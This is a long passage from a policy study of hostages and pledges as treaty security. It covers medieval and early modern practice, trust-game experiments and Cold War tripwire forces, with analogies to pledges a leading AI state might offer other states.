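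Vattel was astonished by this exception. He argued that the holder had the hostage only because of the treaty, so detaining him for another purpose abused the trust on which he had come. If holders could do this, giving hostages would never be safe, because princes could always find a pretext for keeping them. In 1353 Zurich gave hostages to Duke Albert of Austria as security that it would accept the result of an arbitration. The arbitrators were biased, and Zurich complained but accepted their decision. The duke made new demands and kept the hostages anyway. Vattel's argument is clearly stronger than Grotius's, because the exception would raise the risk that a giver loses the pledge after keeping his word.

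If a ruler's promise was personal, it ended when he died and the hostages went free. If it bound the state, it passed to his successors and the hostages remained bound. Grotius added that a hostage who stood in for a prisoner was free if the prisoner died. The French could have used this rule in 1364 to argue that John's death released his hostages. Edward could have answered that they were security for the ransom and the treaty, not for John's person. A pledge meant to outlast the government that gives it needs to state plainly that it binds successors.

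Vattel also argued that if a hostage inherited a throne, the holder should exchange him for others of equal value, because the giver had pledged a prince, not a king. He used the sons of Francis I as his example. If Francis had died while keeping the treaty, Charles would have had to release the dauphin. If Francis had died after breaking it, Charles could fairly have taken advantage of holding the new king of France, who would have been a far more valuable hostage than the dauphin.

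Hostages were not supposed to escape. Grotius thought this was especially clear if they had promised to stay in return for freedom of movement, as Louis of Anjou had at Calais. Vattel said that a state that gave hostages must send back any who fled, as Rome did in the legend of Cloelia, a girl who escaped from the Etruscan king Porsenna. The state also had to pay for its hostages' keep and compensate them for what they went through. Vattel thought a subject had to serve as a hostage if his ruler chose him. But a ruler who then broke his word wronged the hostages as well as the other side, because he had no right to sacrifice their liberty without good reason.

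Grotius let the holder of a pledge detain property more freely than people, because confining a person was the greater evil. Unless the treaty said otherwise, the holder could keep a pledged object for some other debt, but the passing of time did not cancel the giver's right to redeem it. Vattel added that the holder of a pledged town could not alter it, or interfere in its government beyond what his own security required. He had to protect the town from damage and return it in the condition he had received it in. If the giver defaulted, the holder could keep the town until he was paid the debt or fair compensation.

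A modern pledge of equipment would need similar terms. If the holder used the equipment, copied it or let it decay, the giver might have little to recover and so less reason to keep its promise.

### Why rulers stopped giving hostages

European opinion against killing hostages probably weakened them as security without making them useless. It is one explanation for the end of the practice, since rulers had less to fear from a breach if a civilised holder could not kill their hostages and might be expected to entertain them at court. The jurists' writings and the case of the two peers in Paris fit this explanation. But medieval holders rarely killed hostages either, and the French princes, who survived, still brought a ransom of two million crowns. European rulers also went on giving hostages for more than a century after Grotius condemned killing them.

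A second explanation is that governments became less personal. In 1526 Francis I alone decided whether France would keep its promise, and Charles V held his sons. In 1748 British policy depended on ministers, Parliament and public opinion, and no pair of noblemen mattered enough to all of them. This would explain why hostages became less effective even where holders could still detain them for years. The explanation fits Britain better than France, Prussia or Russia, where monarchs still made the important decisions and had children they could have exchanged but did not.

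Perhaps rulers found better securities that did not require anyone to give up a child. The Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, in *Of public compacts, which put an end to war*, listed hostages alongside pledges and guarantees as ways to make a peace treaty more certain. A pledge, such as a town or a sum of money, could compensate the holder. A guarantee was a promise by a powerful third state to enforce the treaty, which it could do by sending an army.

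These alternatives also had faults. France was one of several powers that guaranteed the right of Maria Theresa, daughter of the emperor Charles VI, to inherit his lands. When he died in 1740, France backed the rival claims of Bavaria, and the war that followed lasted until the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle. France's excuse was that a guarantee could not override the rights of a third party. Vattel accepted the principle but left open whether France had applied it honestly. After that, the British and French had some reason to prefer two peers as hostages over another guarantee.

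The reaction in Britain suggests that pride also played a part. Giving hostages had long marked the giver as the inferior or less trusted party. Governments that insisted on formal equality may have disliked doing so even when the hostages came to no harm.

The change in government seems the most important of these causes, helped by the availability of money and territory as substitutes, but the evidence is not enough to separate them with confidence. If so, sending a president's daughter to live abroad would be cruel and might also fail to secure the promise, because the people who decide whether to keep it may be other officials or her father's successors, who would not lose a child if they broke it. Hostage-taking is also now illegal. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid it in war, and the 1979 United Nations convention requires its 176 parties to prosecute or extradite hostage-takers.

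## What historians' surveys of many hostages show

Bennett and Weikert suspect that the best-known medieval hostage cases were exceptional, and Walker had a similar suspicion about the ancient ones. To find out how hostage agreements usually turned out, historians have to collect many of them, which few had tried to do until recently. Bachrach notes that hostages appear in every kind of medieval source, but that scholars paid them little attention before Kosto's 2012 book.

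### Kosto's collection

Kosto studied Europe from about 400 to 1400. Olsson (2019) reports in *The Hostages of the Northmen* that Kosto tried to review every hostage agreement between 500 and 1000 and found 325, from the Celtic and Scandinavian borderlands to Russia and Central Asia. Kosto's whole collection seems to contain about 1,500 cases, so most probably date from after 1000. Rulers may not have given hostages more often in those later centuries, because far more documents survive from them.

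Kosto counted only people who were given as security and actually lost their freedom. Before the eleventh century, most hostages secured treaties and submissions between rulers who were also bound by kinship and alliance. After that, women appear more often as hostages, and more of the agreements concern money.

Kosto found that those who gave hostages often broke their agreements, but that holders seldom killed the hostages. A blog post, Strange History's *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012), reports that he counted about 1,500 cases, with hostages killed in about thirty. *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation* (Kaljusaar, 2016) cites him for the claim that holders executed under 2% of hostages. The two figures are close but may not measure the same thing, since the first is a share of cases and the second a share of hostages, and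 one case can involve many hostages.

Both figures include agreements that the givers kept, so neither measures what a ruler risked by breaking his word. If givers broke a third of the 1,500 agreements, and every killing followed a breach, the chance of a killing after a breach would be 30 in 500, or 6%. That is three times the overall rate, but still low for a system that supposedly rested on the threat of death.

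### Why a rarely executed threat could work

Perhaps even a small chance of losing a son was enough to deter a breach. By the earlier condition, *pK* > *G*, a 6% chance of death deters a breach only if the giver values his son at about seventeen times what he would gain from it. A father might well value his son that highly compared with a year's tribute, but many rulers would not compared with their country's independence.

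Olsson calls violence against Viking Age hostages "extremely rare", but finds that holders were most likely to harm large groups of hostages that only one side had given. Anger, a crisis or ignorance of who the hostages were could also make violence more likely. In one of the worst cases, at Sandwich in England, the Danish leader Cnut mutilated hostages whom the English had given to his father. Bennett and Weikert describe the survivors as a lasting reminder of what could happen when an oath was broken.

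Kaljusaar studied the thirteenth-century crusades in Livonia (roughly modern Latvia and Estonia) and Prussia, where German and Danish conquerors demanded hostages from local nobles on at least forty known occasions. He found only two cases in which the conquerors executed or maimed hostages. Both occurred during a Prussian revolt in the 1260s against the Teutonic Knights, a German military order.

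In the first case, the starving garrison of Heilsberg escaped from a siege with twelve hostages, blinded them and sent them back to their fathers. Kaljusaar thinks the garrison wanted to frighten other Prussians whose sons the Knights still held. A holder can give up some hostages and still have leverage if it keeps others, as Schelling's point about splitting a pledge suggests. In the second case, Prussians besieging Bartenstein killed two respected German soldiers and boasted about it. The garrison hanged thirty noblemen's sons from the castle walls, one by one, which enraged the besiegers and did little to help the defenders.

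Fear of such exceptions cannot have been enough on its own, since the Prussians had attacked Bartenstein while it held thirty of their nobles' sons. But those who held hostages clearly expected fear to have some effect. The Danish chronicler Saxo Grammaticus describes a king who threatened to hang a hostage without meaning to do it.

Honour is another possible explanation. Lavelle argues in *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England* that early English hostages were closely tied to the status of rulers. In Irish law, a king's rank depended partly on the hostages he held. A ruler who broke an agreement could therefore lose his reputation even if his son came home unharmed. Honour also restrained the holder, because mistreating a hostage without cause was shameful.

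The evidence for this is thin, as Lavelle has only four written or pictorial references to English hostages before the ninth century. In one, the Northumbrian king Oswiu fought the Mercians in 655 while their queen held his son Ecgfrith. The historian Bede does not suggest that they harmed the boy. Lavelle points out that the Northumbrians may have held Mercian hostages too, in which case fear of retaliation would explain Ecgfrith's survival just as well as honour.

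Honour probably worked best between people who agreed on what was shameful. After the Viking invasions of England, groups with different expectations had to make agreements, and in earlier work on that period Lavelle put more weight on the threat of violence. States that disagree about what counts as domination could not rely much on shame to secure a promise.

A holder could also hurt a family simply by keeping the hostage. Baltic hostages seem to have stayed for about ten years, during which a noble family was without a son who might have married well, fought beside his father or learned to rule. There is good evidence that families minded this. During a revolt in 1223, Estonians exchanged captured German knights and merchants for their sons. In 1249 the prince of Pomerelia, on the Baltic coast, accepted harsh terms from the Teutonic Knights in return for his son's release.

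Both fathers and princes paid to recover hostages after fighting had broken out, as Francis I did after breaking the Treaty of Madrid, so the prospect of separation had not kept the peace. A son's absence hurts his family from the first day, whether or not his father keeps the agreement, so it deters a breach only if a breach would prolong it. A holder who meant to keep the boy for ten years anyway had much less left to threaten.

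Where money was involved, some hostages had a more direct reason to see that the promise was kept. Early Irish law distinguished an ordinary hostage from an *aitire*, or "between-man", who stayed free unless the person he had guaranteed failed to pay compensation after a dispute. He could then become a hostage for ten days, so he had good reason to press the debtor before payment was due. King John of England could also fine or imprison barons who had given him hostages, so he did not have to choose between killing a boy and doing nothing.

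This explains later debts and ransoms, such as the one agreed at Brétigny, better than it explains early treaties in which the hostages were children with no money of their own. It also suggests arranging for a company to lose money if its government breaks a promise to a forgoing state, because the company would then have a reason to lobby the government to keep it.

Holders also usually had little to gain from killing a hostage. Kaljusaar observes that live hostages still gave the holder leverage and could be traded, and that killing them was likely to inflame a revolt. Some holders had also grown fond of the boys. When one Prussian refused to pay taxes, the Teutonic Knights killed him but left his hostage son unharmed.

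No single explanation fits all the cases. The best direct evidence is for detention and its effect on bargaining, but most of it comes from after one side had broken the treaty. The record is clearer about why holders kept hostages alive than about how often hostages prevented a breach.

### Guests, pupils and converts

Hostages could also be useful to the holder after they went home. The hostages Joel Allen describes as Rome's guests and pupils might later become friendly rulers. Strange History compares them to foster children, because a foreign prince educated among senators' sons could help prevent misunderstandings between his people and Rome.

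This is meant to change what the son will want when he takes over, rather than to threaten the father with punishment for breaking his promise. That could be more valuable than punishment when a promise must outlast the ruler who made it.

The results were mixed. The future Duncan II of Scotland grew up as a hostage in England, was knighted there and took the Scottish throne in 1094 with English support. Gottschalk, a prince of the Slavic Wends south of the Baltic, spent his youth as a hostage in Germany. His subjects overthrew him in 1066, possibly because he seemed too German and too Christian. A hostage who came home with the holder's values could lose the influence that had made him worth teaching. Suspicion that Rome favoured Philip V's son Demetrius had an even worse result.

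In Livonia and Prussia, the conquerors wanted the hostages to help convert the hostages' own people. In 1220 the head of a crusading order offered defeated Estonian elders "a perpetual peace" if they accepted baptism and gave their sons as hostages. Some historians think the boys trained in German monasteries and returned as missionaries, but Kaljusaar finds practically no direct evidence for this. He thinks many were more likely to become Christian nobles who would support the new rulers.

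Henry Monte, the best-known Prussian hostage, instead led his people in the revolt against the Teutonic Knights. He was probably between ten and fifteen when his father gave him up in 1239, and he lived in the German city of Magdeburg. He returned to Prussia, probably in the early 1250s, and his people chose him as their leader in 1260. His knowledge of the Knights' tactics helped him defeat them repeatedly. Other Prussians who had grown up among the Knights lured them into traps by calling out to them in German.

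Educating a hostage therefore gave the holder some influence but also gave the hostage knowledge he could use against the holder. If a leading AI state sent engineers or equipment as a pledge, the holder could be the one to gain useful knowledge. A state that wanted to protect its secrets would be reluctant to offer such a pledge.

Living among the holder's people could also be dangerous. Around 1230 a private individual in Riga, the main city of Livonia, stabbed a Curonian hostage to death because Curonians had killed his brother in a raid three years earlier. This risk is part of *r* in the earlier model, the chance that the giver loses the pledge even after keeping its promise. A holder can raise *r* through poor security as well as bad faith.

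### How often the stronger side gave hostages

Among the ancient incidents Walker classified, one-sided treaties greatly outnumbered mutual exchanges. Olsson, describing the medieval forms Kosto identified, calls mutual exchanges "far more common" than one-sided ones. If so, stronger parties often gave hostages, provided they received some too.

The difference may come from the kinds of agreement involved. Olsson says mutual exchanges usually secured a temporary ceasefire, after which both sides returned their hostages. A commander could accept such terms without admitting defeat. Rome's peace treaties, by contrast, often secured years of obedience or payments from a defeated enemy.

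It's less clear how often the stronger side gave hostages and received none. The University of St Andrews describes one situation where this could happen, in which people leaving a besieged place might get hostages as a guarantee that nobody would attack them on the way out. The besieger had to promise safety because the people inside would otherwise have stayed behind their walls. Like Charlemagne's promise to Widukind, this one covered a short time and was easy to check.

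In longer one-sided arrangements, the weaker side usually gave the hostages. In Kaljusaar's forty Baltic cases, local elites gave hostages to their conquerors. A shift in power could reverse the roles. Lavelle cites Kosto's finding that the Franks, who had usually received hostages, began giving them to the Vikings after 840.

There were exceptions. In 1249 Prussians killed hostages whom the Teutonic Knights had given them, though the Knights were the stronger power in the long run. And before Christian II sailed away with his Swedish hostages in 1518, he offered hostages of his own to get the Swedish regent to come and meet him. According to a Swedish chronicle that Olsson cites, the regent sent them back because they were too unimportant to secure anything.

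These surveys therefore provide some precedent for a strong state handing over a pledge, but mainly to back a brief promise or as part of an exchange. They provide much less precedent for a one-sided pledge of lasting restraint.

### Royal marriages and war

Counting broken treaties can't show whether hostages prevented any breaches, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. The closest statistical test concerns family ties between rulers. Parks (1996) argues that some medieval political marriages detained women much as hostage agreements detained men.

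*A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) combines royal family trees with records of wars between Christian European monarchies from 1495 to 1918. The data cover 865 pairs of countries and 88,434 pair-years (one pair observed for one year). The two countries were at war with each other in about 4% of pair-years.

For each pair, they counted the links in the shortest chain of living relatives between the two rulers. If one ruler's son had married the other's daughter, the chain had three links: from the first ruler to his son, from the son to his wife, and from her to her father. They scored each connection as one divided by the number of links, which gives this pair one third, and scored unconnected pairs as zero.

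A simple comparison found no reliable relationship between family ties and war. But rulers often arranged marriages because they feared a war, so the most closely connected rulers may also have been the most likely to fight each other. This could hide a real effect, just as giving hostages mainly to distrusted partners could make hostages look useless.

To get around this, Benzell and Cooke looked at what happened when a relative on the shortest chain died, which weakened the connection at a time neither ruler had chosen. They identified 274 of these people and excluded twelve whose deaths might have been political. Seven had been assassinated, four had been executed, and one was a duke hit by a cannonball. They then compared each pair's chance of war in the five years after a death with its usual level, allowing for changes that affected all of Europe in a given year.

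The typical death lowered the connection score by 0.06, about the difference between a chain of four links and one of five. It raised the annual chance of war by 1.65 percentage points (with a margin of error of 0.8), an increase of about 40% over the usual 4%. Wars became more likely both to start and to continue.

If two rulers' only connection were a marriage between their children, losing it would lower the score by a third. Benzell and Cooke estimate that this would raise the annual chance of war by 9.2 percentage points. *Family ties* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, gives 9.5. These larger figures assume that the effect stays proportional for changes in the score much larger than those that usually occurred.

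The deaths of other close relatives, who were not necessarily on the shortest chain, did not produce the same increase in war, which is evidence against the idea that royal deaths caused wars through grief or political confusion. It is harder to explain why war was already somewhat more common just before the deaths on the chain. Benzell and Cooke suggest that dying relatives stopped acting as go-betweens before they died, or that historians dated some wars too early. Both are possible, but the pattern leaves some doubt about the size of the effect.

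Even if the effect is real, holding hostages may not be the cause. A princess at a foreign court could carry messages, calm a dispute or spy for her father, and her children might inherit both thrones. Her husband's family had no agreed right to harm or detain her if her father broke a promise. Much of the evidence also comes from rulers connected through four or five family links, where it's hard to see whom either ruler could have held hostage.

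The result is better evidence that rulers' personal ties could affect decisions about war. The effect was larger earlier in the period, when monarchs had more personal power. This fits the idea that hostages became less effective as government became less personal.

### What the records leave out

Chroniclers were more likely to write about revolts, betrayals and royal children than about a minor noble's son who was held for two years and sent home. This probably makes hostage agreements look less reliable than they were. It may also make killings look more common, since a chronicler was more likely to mention a hanging than an ordinary release. Kaljusaar argues that Baltic chroniclers treated the two atrocities as extraordinary and would have recorded any others. But Bennett and Weikert point out that many hostages appear in the records only once. Some of them may have died in captivity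 unrecorded.

The larger problem is that parties demanded hostages when they already distrusted each other. Suppose that 60% of dangerous agreements would fail without hostages and 40% with them, while only 20% of safe agreements fail without any. If rulers take hostages only for the dangerous ones, a historian will find that agreements with hostages fail twice as often as agreements without. Yet the hostages have prevented a third of the failures that would otherwise have happened. (These figures are invented, but any large difference in danger can have the same effect.)

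Historians could in principle apply Benzell and Cooke's method to hostages by checking whether givers became more likely to break an agreement after a hostage died of natural causes. But they would need to know when each hostage died, whether the giver had to send a replacement and how soon the news reached the giver, and a single mention in a chronicle rarely gives any of these.

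## Laboratory and survey experiments on pledges and assurances

Unlike historians, experimenters can decide who gets the chance to post a pledge. They can then count how often people trust and cheat with and without one.

Raub and Keren ran several experiments to test a model of this kind in *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993). In a companion article, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (1993), they used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting (cheating), but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the usual version with pledges, each player first decides whether to deposit money he will lose if he defects. Each then learns what the other deposited and chooses whether to cooperate.

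Raub and Keren found support for two explanations of what players did. One is the familiar idea that a pledge works if it makes cheating unprofitable. The other is that people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad for them, which game theorists call a maximin strategy.

A later prisoner's dilemma experiment with 216 participants suggests that the worst possible outcome strongly affects whether people post pledges. Making cooperation profitable for both players was necessary but not enough. Players reliably posted pledges and cooperated when doing so was also the safest choice. A fee for posting deterred many of them, while a bonus made no difference.

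A forgoing state that reasons this way might reject a pledge large enough to restrain the leader, because the state's worst outcome would still be domination.

### Pledges that are too small

*Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) provides the clearest evidence on the size of the pledge. The experiment had 288 participants, mostly students at two English universities, half of them investors and half allocators. An investor started each round with 2 points and could keep them or hand them over. If handed over, they became 8 points, and the allocator either split these equally or kept them all.

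An allocator ended up with 8 points if he kept all the proceeds and 4 if he split them. In some sessions he could first put 3 or 6 points in escrow, which he would forfeit by keeping everything. A pledge of 3 was too small to deter cheating, since he would still end up with 5 points, but a pledge of 6 was large enough because cheating would leave him with 2. Forfeited points disappeared rather than going to the investor as compensation.

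Everyone played five rounds without pledges and then ten under the rules for their session. In those ten rounds, each investor met each allocator once. In some sessions a computer, rather than the allocator, set the pledge.

| Pledge | Who set it | Investors who trusted | Allocators who then split | Average return on 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | – | 40% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 3, the largest possible | Allocator | 59% | 39% | 1.6 |
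| 3, the largest possible | Computer | 59% | 43% | 1.7 |
| 3, when 6 was possible | Allocator | 23% | 38% | 1.5 |
| 3, when 6 was possible | Computer | 32% | 35% | 1.4 |
| 6 | Allocator | 92% | 97% | 3.9 |
| 6 | Computer | 100% | 95% | 3.8 |

When investors trusted, the large pledge cut the rate of betrayal from 59% to between 3% and 5%. Allocators who could post 6 points did so 76% of the time. It's a little surprising that they didn't do it more often, since posting was free and an allocator who split always got his points back.

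When allocators could post only a small pledge of at most 3 points, investors trusted those who posted 3 much more often than they trusted allocators in sessions without pledges. But allocators with 3 points at stake betrayed them about as often as those with nothing at stake, and investors lost money on average. Over the ten rounds in which allocators chose whether to post 3 points, the share who split fell from about half to zero, and investors gradually became more cautious.

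A state deciding whether to give up frontier AI may not get ten rounds to learn this. If it accepts a pledge that looks generous but that the leader values less than domination, it may discover the mistake only after it can no longer withdraw.

Investors were also less willing to accept 3 points when they knew that 6 had been possible, even when the computer had chosen the amount, so they can't have been judging only the allocator's motives. When allocators could post something but chose to post nothing, investors trusted them 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 40% in sessions where nobody could post. Leading states might face a similar problem if pledges became normal, because refusing to give one would then look like a warning sign.

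Weak penalties can also make behaviour worse. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by Houser and colleagues (2004) in which investors could threaten to punish allocators who returned too little. Allocators usually returned something when there was no threat and returned what the investor had asked for when the threat was severe, but they often returned nothing when it was mild. One explanation is that people stop feeling obliged and treat a small penalty as a price they are willing to pay. Bracht and Feltovich found only limited signs of this in their own data.

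### Paying the victim

Raub reports that trust and cooperation rose strongly when the victim of a breach received the forfeited pledge. His evidence comes from experiments by Snijders (1996), Snijders and Buskens (2001), and Raub and Keren.

The investor's worst outcome may help explain this. In the game with investors and allocators, an investor who hands over her 2 points can end up with nothing, even if the allocator has posted 6. If she received the forfeited 6 points, her worst outcome would be better than not investing, so she would no longer have to think about the allocator's incentives or trust that he understood them.

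Compensation isn't always necessary for trust, though. More than nine in ten investors trusted allocators who had posted 6 points, even though betrayed investors received no compensation. The investors knew exactly how much an allocator would lose by betraying them, and that the loss was certain. Raub suggests varying the chance of an accident to test whether compensation matters more when an honest partner may fail through bad luck.

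Andreoni (2005), which Bracht and Feltovich also describe, tested a different kind of compensation. An investor unhappy with the allocator's decision could cancel the transaction, leaving both players with what they would have had without it. Trust and returns were highest under this guarantee, whether the allocator had offered it or the experimenter had required it. The guarantee both repaid the victim and took away the cheater's gain, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

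Andreoni also let some allocators offer a guarantee that they were free to ignore. Even this offer raised trust and returns, though less than a binding guarantee did. Allocators who made the offer were more likely to behave well, so investors were right to pay attention to it. The small pledges in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment did not predict good behavior.

### Offered or demanded

Schelling and Williamson wrote about people who choose to bind themselves, but most treaty hostages came from rulers who had little choice. *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) tested whether this difference affects trust.

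In one experiment, 313 Japanese students read a story about a well-known restaurant chain that had used chicken from a country with bird flu. In one version, the company volunteered to let an outside committee inspect it and promised to close if the committee found any deception. In another, it accepted the same terms after the government and consumer groups demanded them. A third version mentioned no such arrangement. In the first two versions, the committee found nothing wrong and disbanded, so the company no longer risked having to close when the students gave their opinions.

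Students rated the company's honesty and concern for customers from 1 to 5 before and after reading the story. The rating fell by only 0.02 when the company had volunteered a pledge, but by 0.70 when it had given in to demands for one and by 0.86 when it had done nothing.

The company's motives had less effect on the students' plans. The students were equally willing to eat there whether or not the company had volunteered, and more willing in both cases than if it had offered nothing. The researchers wondered whether tastes and convenience had hidden an effect, so they ran a game with real money.

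In one experiment, 44 students each received 500 yen (about $5) and could give some or all of it to a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner would take the money to another room, where the staff would triple it, and could then either come back to share the total or leave with everything. Before going, the partner left a wallet and phone behind, sometimes because the partner offered to and sometimes because the experimenter required it. The students gave about the same amount in both cases.

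The experimenter then pretended that leaving the wallet and phone had been a mistake and restarted the game without them. Students whose partner had volunteered to leave the items gave more than before, while those whose partner had been told to leave them gave less.

This fits Bracht and Feltovich's results, in which investors trusted a computer's pledge as readily as an allocator's own. People seem to care mainly that a sufficient pledge is in place, and their view of why the giver posted it matters more once it is gone. A leading AI state that volunteered a pledge might therefore earn goodwill that outlasted the pledge, though perhaps only until the government that volunteered it left office.

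A voluntary offer may also be least reassuring to the people who most need reassurance. In both of Nakayachi and Watabe's company stories (the other was about a piano maker), the difference between volunteering and complying was larger among students who already liked the company.

Slovic (1993) surveyed people on what would increase their trust in a nuclear power plant. Only one of the events he asked about made a substantial difference, which was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Such a board could stop a danger before it did any harm, which a pledge forfeited afterwards cannot do. The board would be a useful model for an AI treaty if outsiders could really switch off the leader's systems, but a leader would probably find that much harder to accept than losing a deposit.

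### Groups, small steps and delays

Treaties often have many members, each of which would like the others to bear the cost. Cherry and McEvoy (2013) studied this problem in experiments modelled on treaties whose members pay a deposit and lose it if they don't comply.

In a hypothetical example, five countries can each spend 10 on something that gives all five a benefit of 4 each. If all five contribute, each is 10 better off. A country that keeps its 10 while the others contribute is 16 better off, so it gains 6 by cheating, and the risk of losing a deposit of more than 6 should deter it. But a country that never joins the treaty is also 16 better off if the others contribute, and it risks no deposit. A deposit can therefore make members comply without giving any country a reason to join, unless the treaty takes effect only when all five have joined.

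Evidence from related group games is encouraging. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by Falkinger and colleagues (2000) in which a fixed rule rewarded people who contributed more than average to a common fund and fined those who contributed less. Contributions rose substantially, but by less than the theory predicted, partly because people had already been giving more than purely self-interested people would. The rule applied automatically in the experiment, but governments would have to agree on it and then collect the fines, which is why taking deposits in advance is attractive.

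Players can also build up their exposure in steps. In *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability*, Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017) let people choose how badly the other player could punish them. Some had to choose all at once, while others could increase their vulnerability a little at a time and make each increase depend on what the other player did. Cooperation developed only when players could make themselves vulnerable in one of these two ways, and those who wanted to cooperate exposed themselves more when they could do it gradually. This supports Schelling's advice to split a large exchange into small ones. It also suggests that a leading AI state might pledge more in total if other states took matching steps, such as closing their own programmes in stages.

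Time alone may do little to weaken a promise. Ederer and Schneider (2018), in *The Persistent Power of Promises*, let people exchange messages and then made some of them wait three weeks before they acted. Communication still raised trust and cooperation by about 50%. However, the experiment did not test whether promises hold when the person who made them becomes more powerful or when a successor has to honour them.

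Raub suggests that posting a pledge might also make the giver want to act consistently with it, so even a small pledge could help. Vieth's *Commitments and reciprocity in trust situations* (2009) reports two laboratory experiments in which people's earlier choices affected their later ones. But the allocators who posted 3 points and then kept everything show that any wish to be consistent can be weak when cheating is profitable.

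### A reputation for restraint

A state could also ask others to rely on its record. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) used survey experiments to study coercion and assurances. Patell and Guest cite them for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible.

This could work in at least two ways. Others may expect a state that has shown restraint in the past to continue doing so. Or they may think it values its reputation too much to break a promise, in which case its reputation acts as a pledge that it forfeits by cheating.

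A state's reputation is likely to be a poor pledge when breaking a promise could bring a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. A dominant state would also need other governments' cooperation less, so a damaged reputation would hurt it least when it was most tempted to break its promise.

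Survey respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of trusting a foreign power. An official who believes a false assurance could lose the country's independence, so officials may demand much more evidence than respondents do.

### What the games leave untested

The stakes were tiny. Bracht and Feltovich paid £1 per point for one of the ten later rounds, so no allocator could lose more than £6 of pledged money. The small stakes may matter less than it seems for ordinary trust, since Bracht and Feltovich cite studies of trust games in poorer countries that used stakes of up to two weeks' income and found broadly similar behaviour. But those games had no pledges, and two weeks' income is still a far smaller stake than national survival.

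Using students is another limitation, though perhaps not the most serious. Officials have more experience of bargaining and can take advice, so they might notice sooner that a pledge of 3 is too small. They also answer to other people and act for institutions whose aims may change after a pledge is made, whereas the student allocator who posts a pledge decides only a minute later whether to cheat.

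The biggest gap between the experiment and historical practice is probably enforcement. In Bracht and Feltovich's game, the computer took the pledge after every breach and never took it from an allocator who had split (*p* = 1 and *r* = 0 in the earlier models). Historical holders often failed to act after a breach, and some kept the pledge without one. The 97% split rate among allocators who posted 6 points is therefore evidence of what a pledge can do when its holder is perfectly reliable. If those allocators had expected to escape forfeiture half the time, their expected loss from a breach would have been 3 points, the same as for the 3-point pledge that failed.

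There also appears to be no experiment in which the giver grows stronger after posting the pledge. Trust games are unequal because only the allocator can cheat, but an investor who refuses to trust keeps her 2 points, and the allocator can't take them. The closest test of rising stakes is a prisoner's dilemma that pairs of people played twice, without pledges. Pairs earned the most when the first game carried about a third of the total stakes. But the stakes rose for both players, and neither gained power over the other.

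A direct test would be fairly easy to run. After the allocator had posted 6 points and the investor had handed over 2, the experimenter could sometimes turn the investor's 2 points into 20 instead of 8. The allocator would then gain 10 points more by keeping everything than by splitting, so the 6-point pledge would no longer deter him. In other sessions, the experimenter could let him pay to get his pledge back before deciding, or require him to add to it as the proceeds grew. Investors would know about these possibilities from the start, and their choices would show how large a pledge people want from someone who may soon have more to gain by keeping everything than he would lose by forfeiting the pledge.

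## What modern states have pledged instead of people

Governments no longer give princes as hostages, but they still put soldiers, money and trade at risk in ways that can make a promise believable. Some of these assets are true pledges, because a government committed them under an agreement that set out what would follow a breach. Others just happened to be within another government's reach when a dispute began, like a foreign merchant whom a medieval king arrested when war broke out. A government can lose both kinds, but only the first provides direct evidence of whether giving security works.

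### Soldiers stationed with an ally

During the Cold War, American, British and French troops guarded West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. Schelling wrote in 1966 that the 12,000 Allied troops there, 7,000 of them American, could do little against the Soviet army except die, but that they would die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". Strategists call a force a tripwire if it is too small to change the outcome of a battle but its deaths would draw its country into the war.

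The American soldiers in West Berlin served as security for Washington's promise to defend the city. A Soviet attack would kill them, so West Berlin never had to decide whether to harm them. But they would be dead whether or not Washington then kept its promise. A president who did nothing stood to lose the respect of voters and allies, so the strength of the pledge depended on how angry they would be.

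Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that governments can count on that anger. By October 1941 German submarines had attacked several American ships, and attacks on two destroyers had killed 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew from both places. However, none of those men was guarding a commitment as prominent as the one to West Berlin, so these cases may understate how Americans would have reacted to deaths there.

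Surveys support the same conclusion. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, Musgrave and Ward (2021) asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on troops stationed abroad. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and people seemed to want revenge more than to protect the country's reputation. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that interviewed the two researchers, concluded that tripwires are misguided. That goes a little too far, since even a modest rise in support might worry an attacker who can't predict what a president will do.

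Soviet archives have weakened Schelling's main example, the West Berlin garrison. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the following decade intended to invade West Berlin. When communist governments discussed closing the border in the summer of 1961, they worried about how the West would respond and did not consider an invasion. Reiter and Poast conclude that there was no attack to deter. But the archives might look the same if the garrison had made an invasion seem so dangerous that nobody planned one. The archives rule out only that the garrison stopped an attack Moscow was already preparing.

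Korea is a better test because the number of troops changed. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim persuaded him that it would be over within days.

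The United States did fight, and Stalin was wrong to think it would arrive too late to matter. The communist victory in China and the first Soviet nuclear test also came between his two decisions, and Reiter and Poast don't claim that the withdrawal of American troops alone caused the war.

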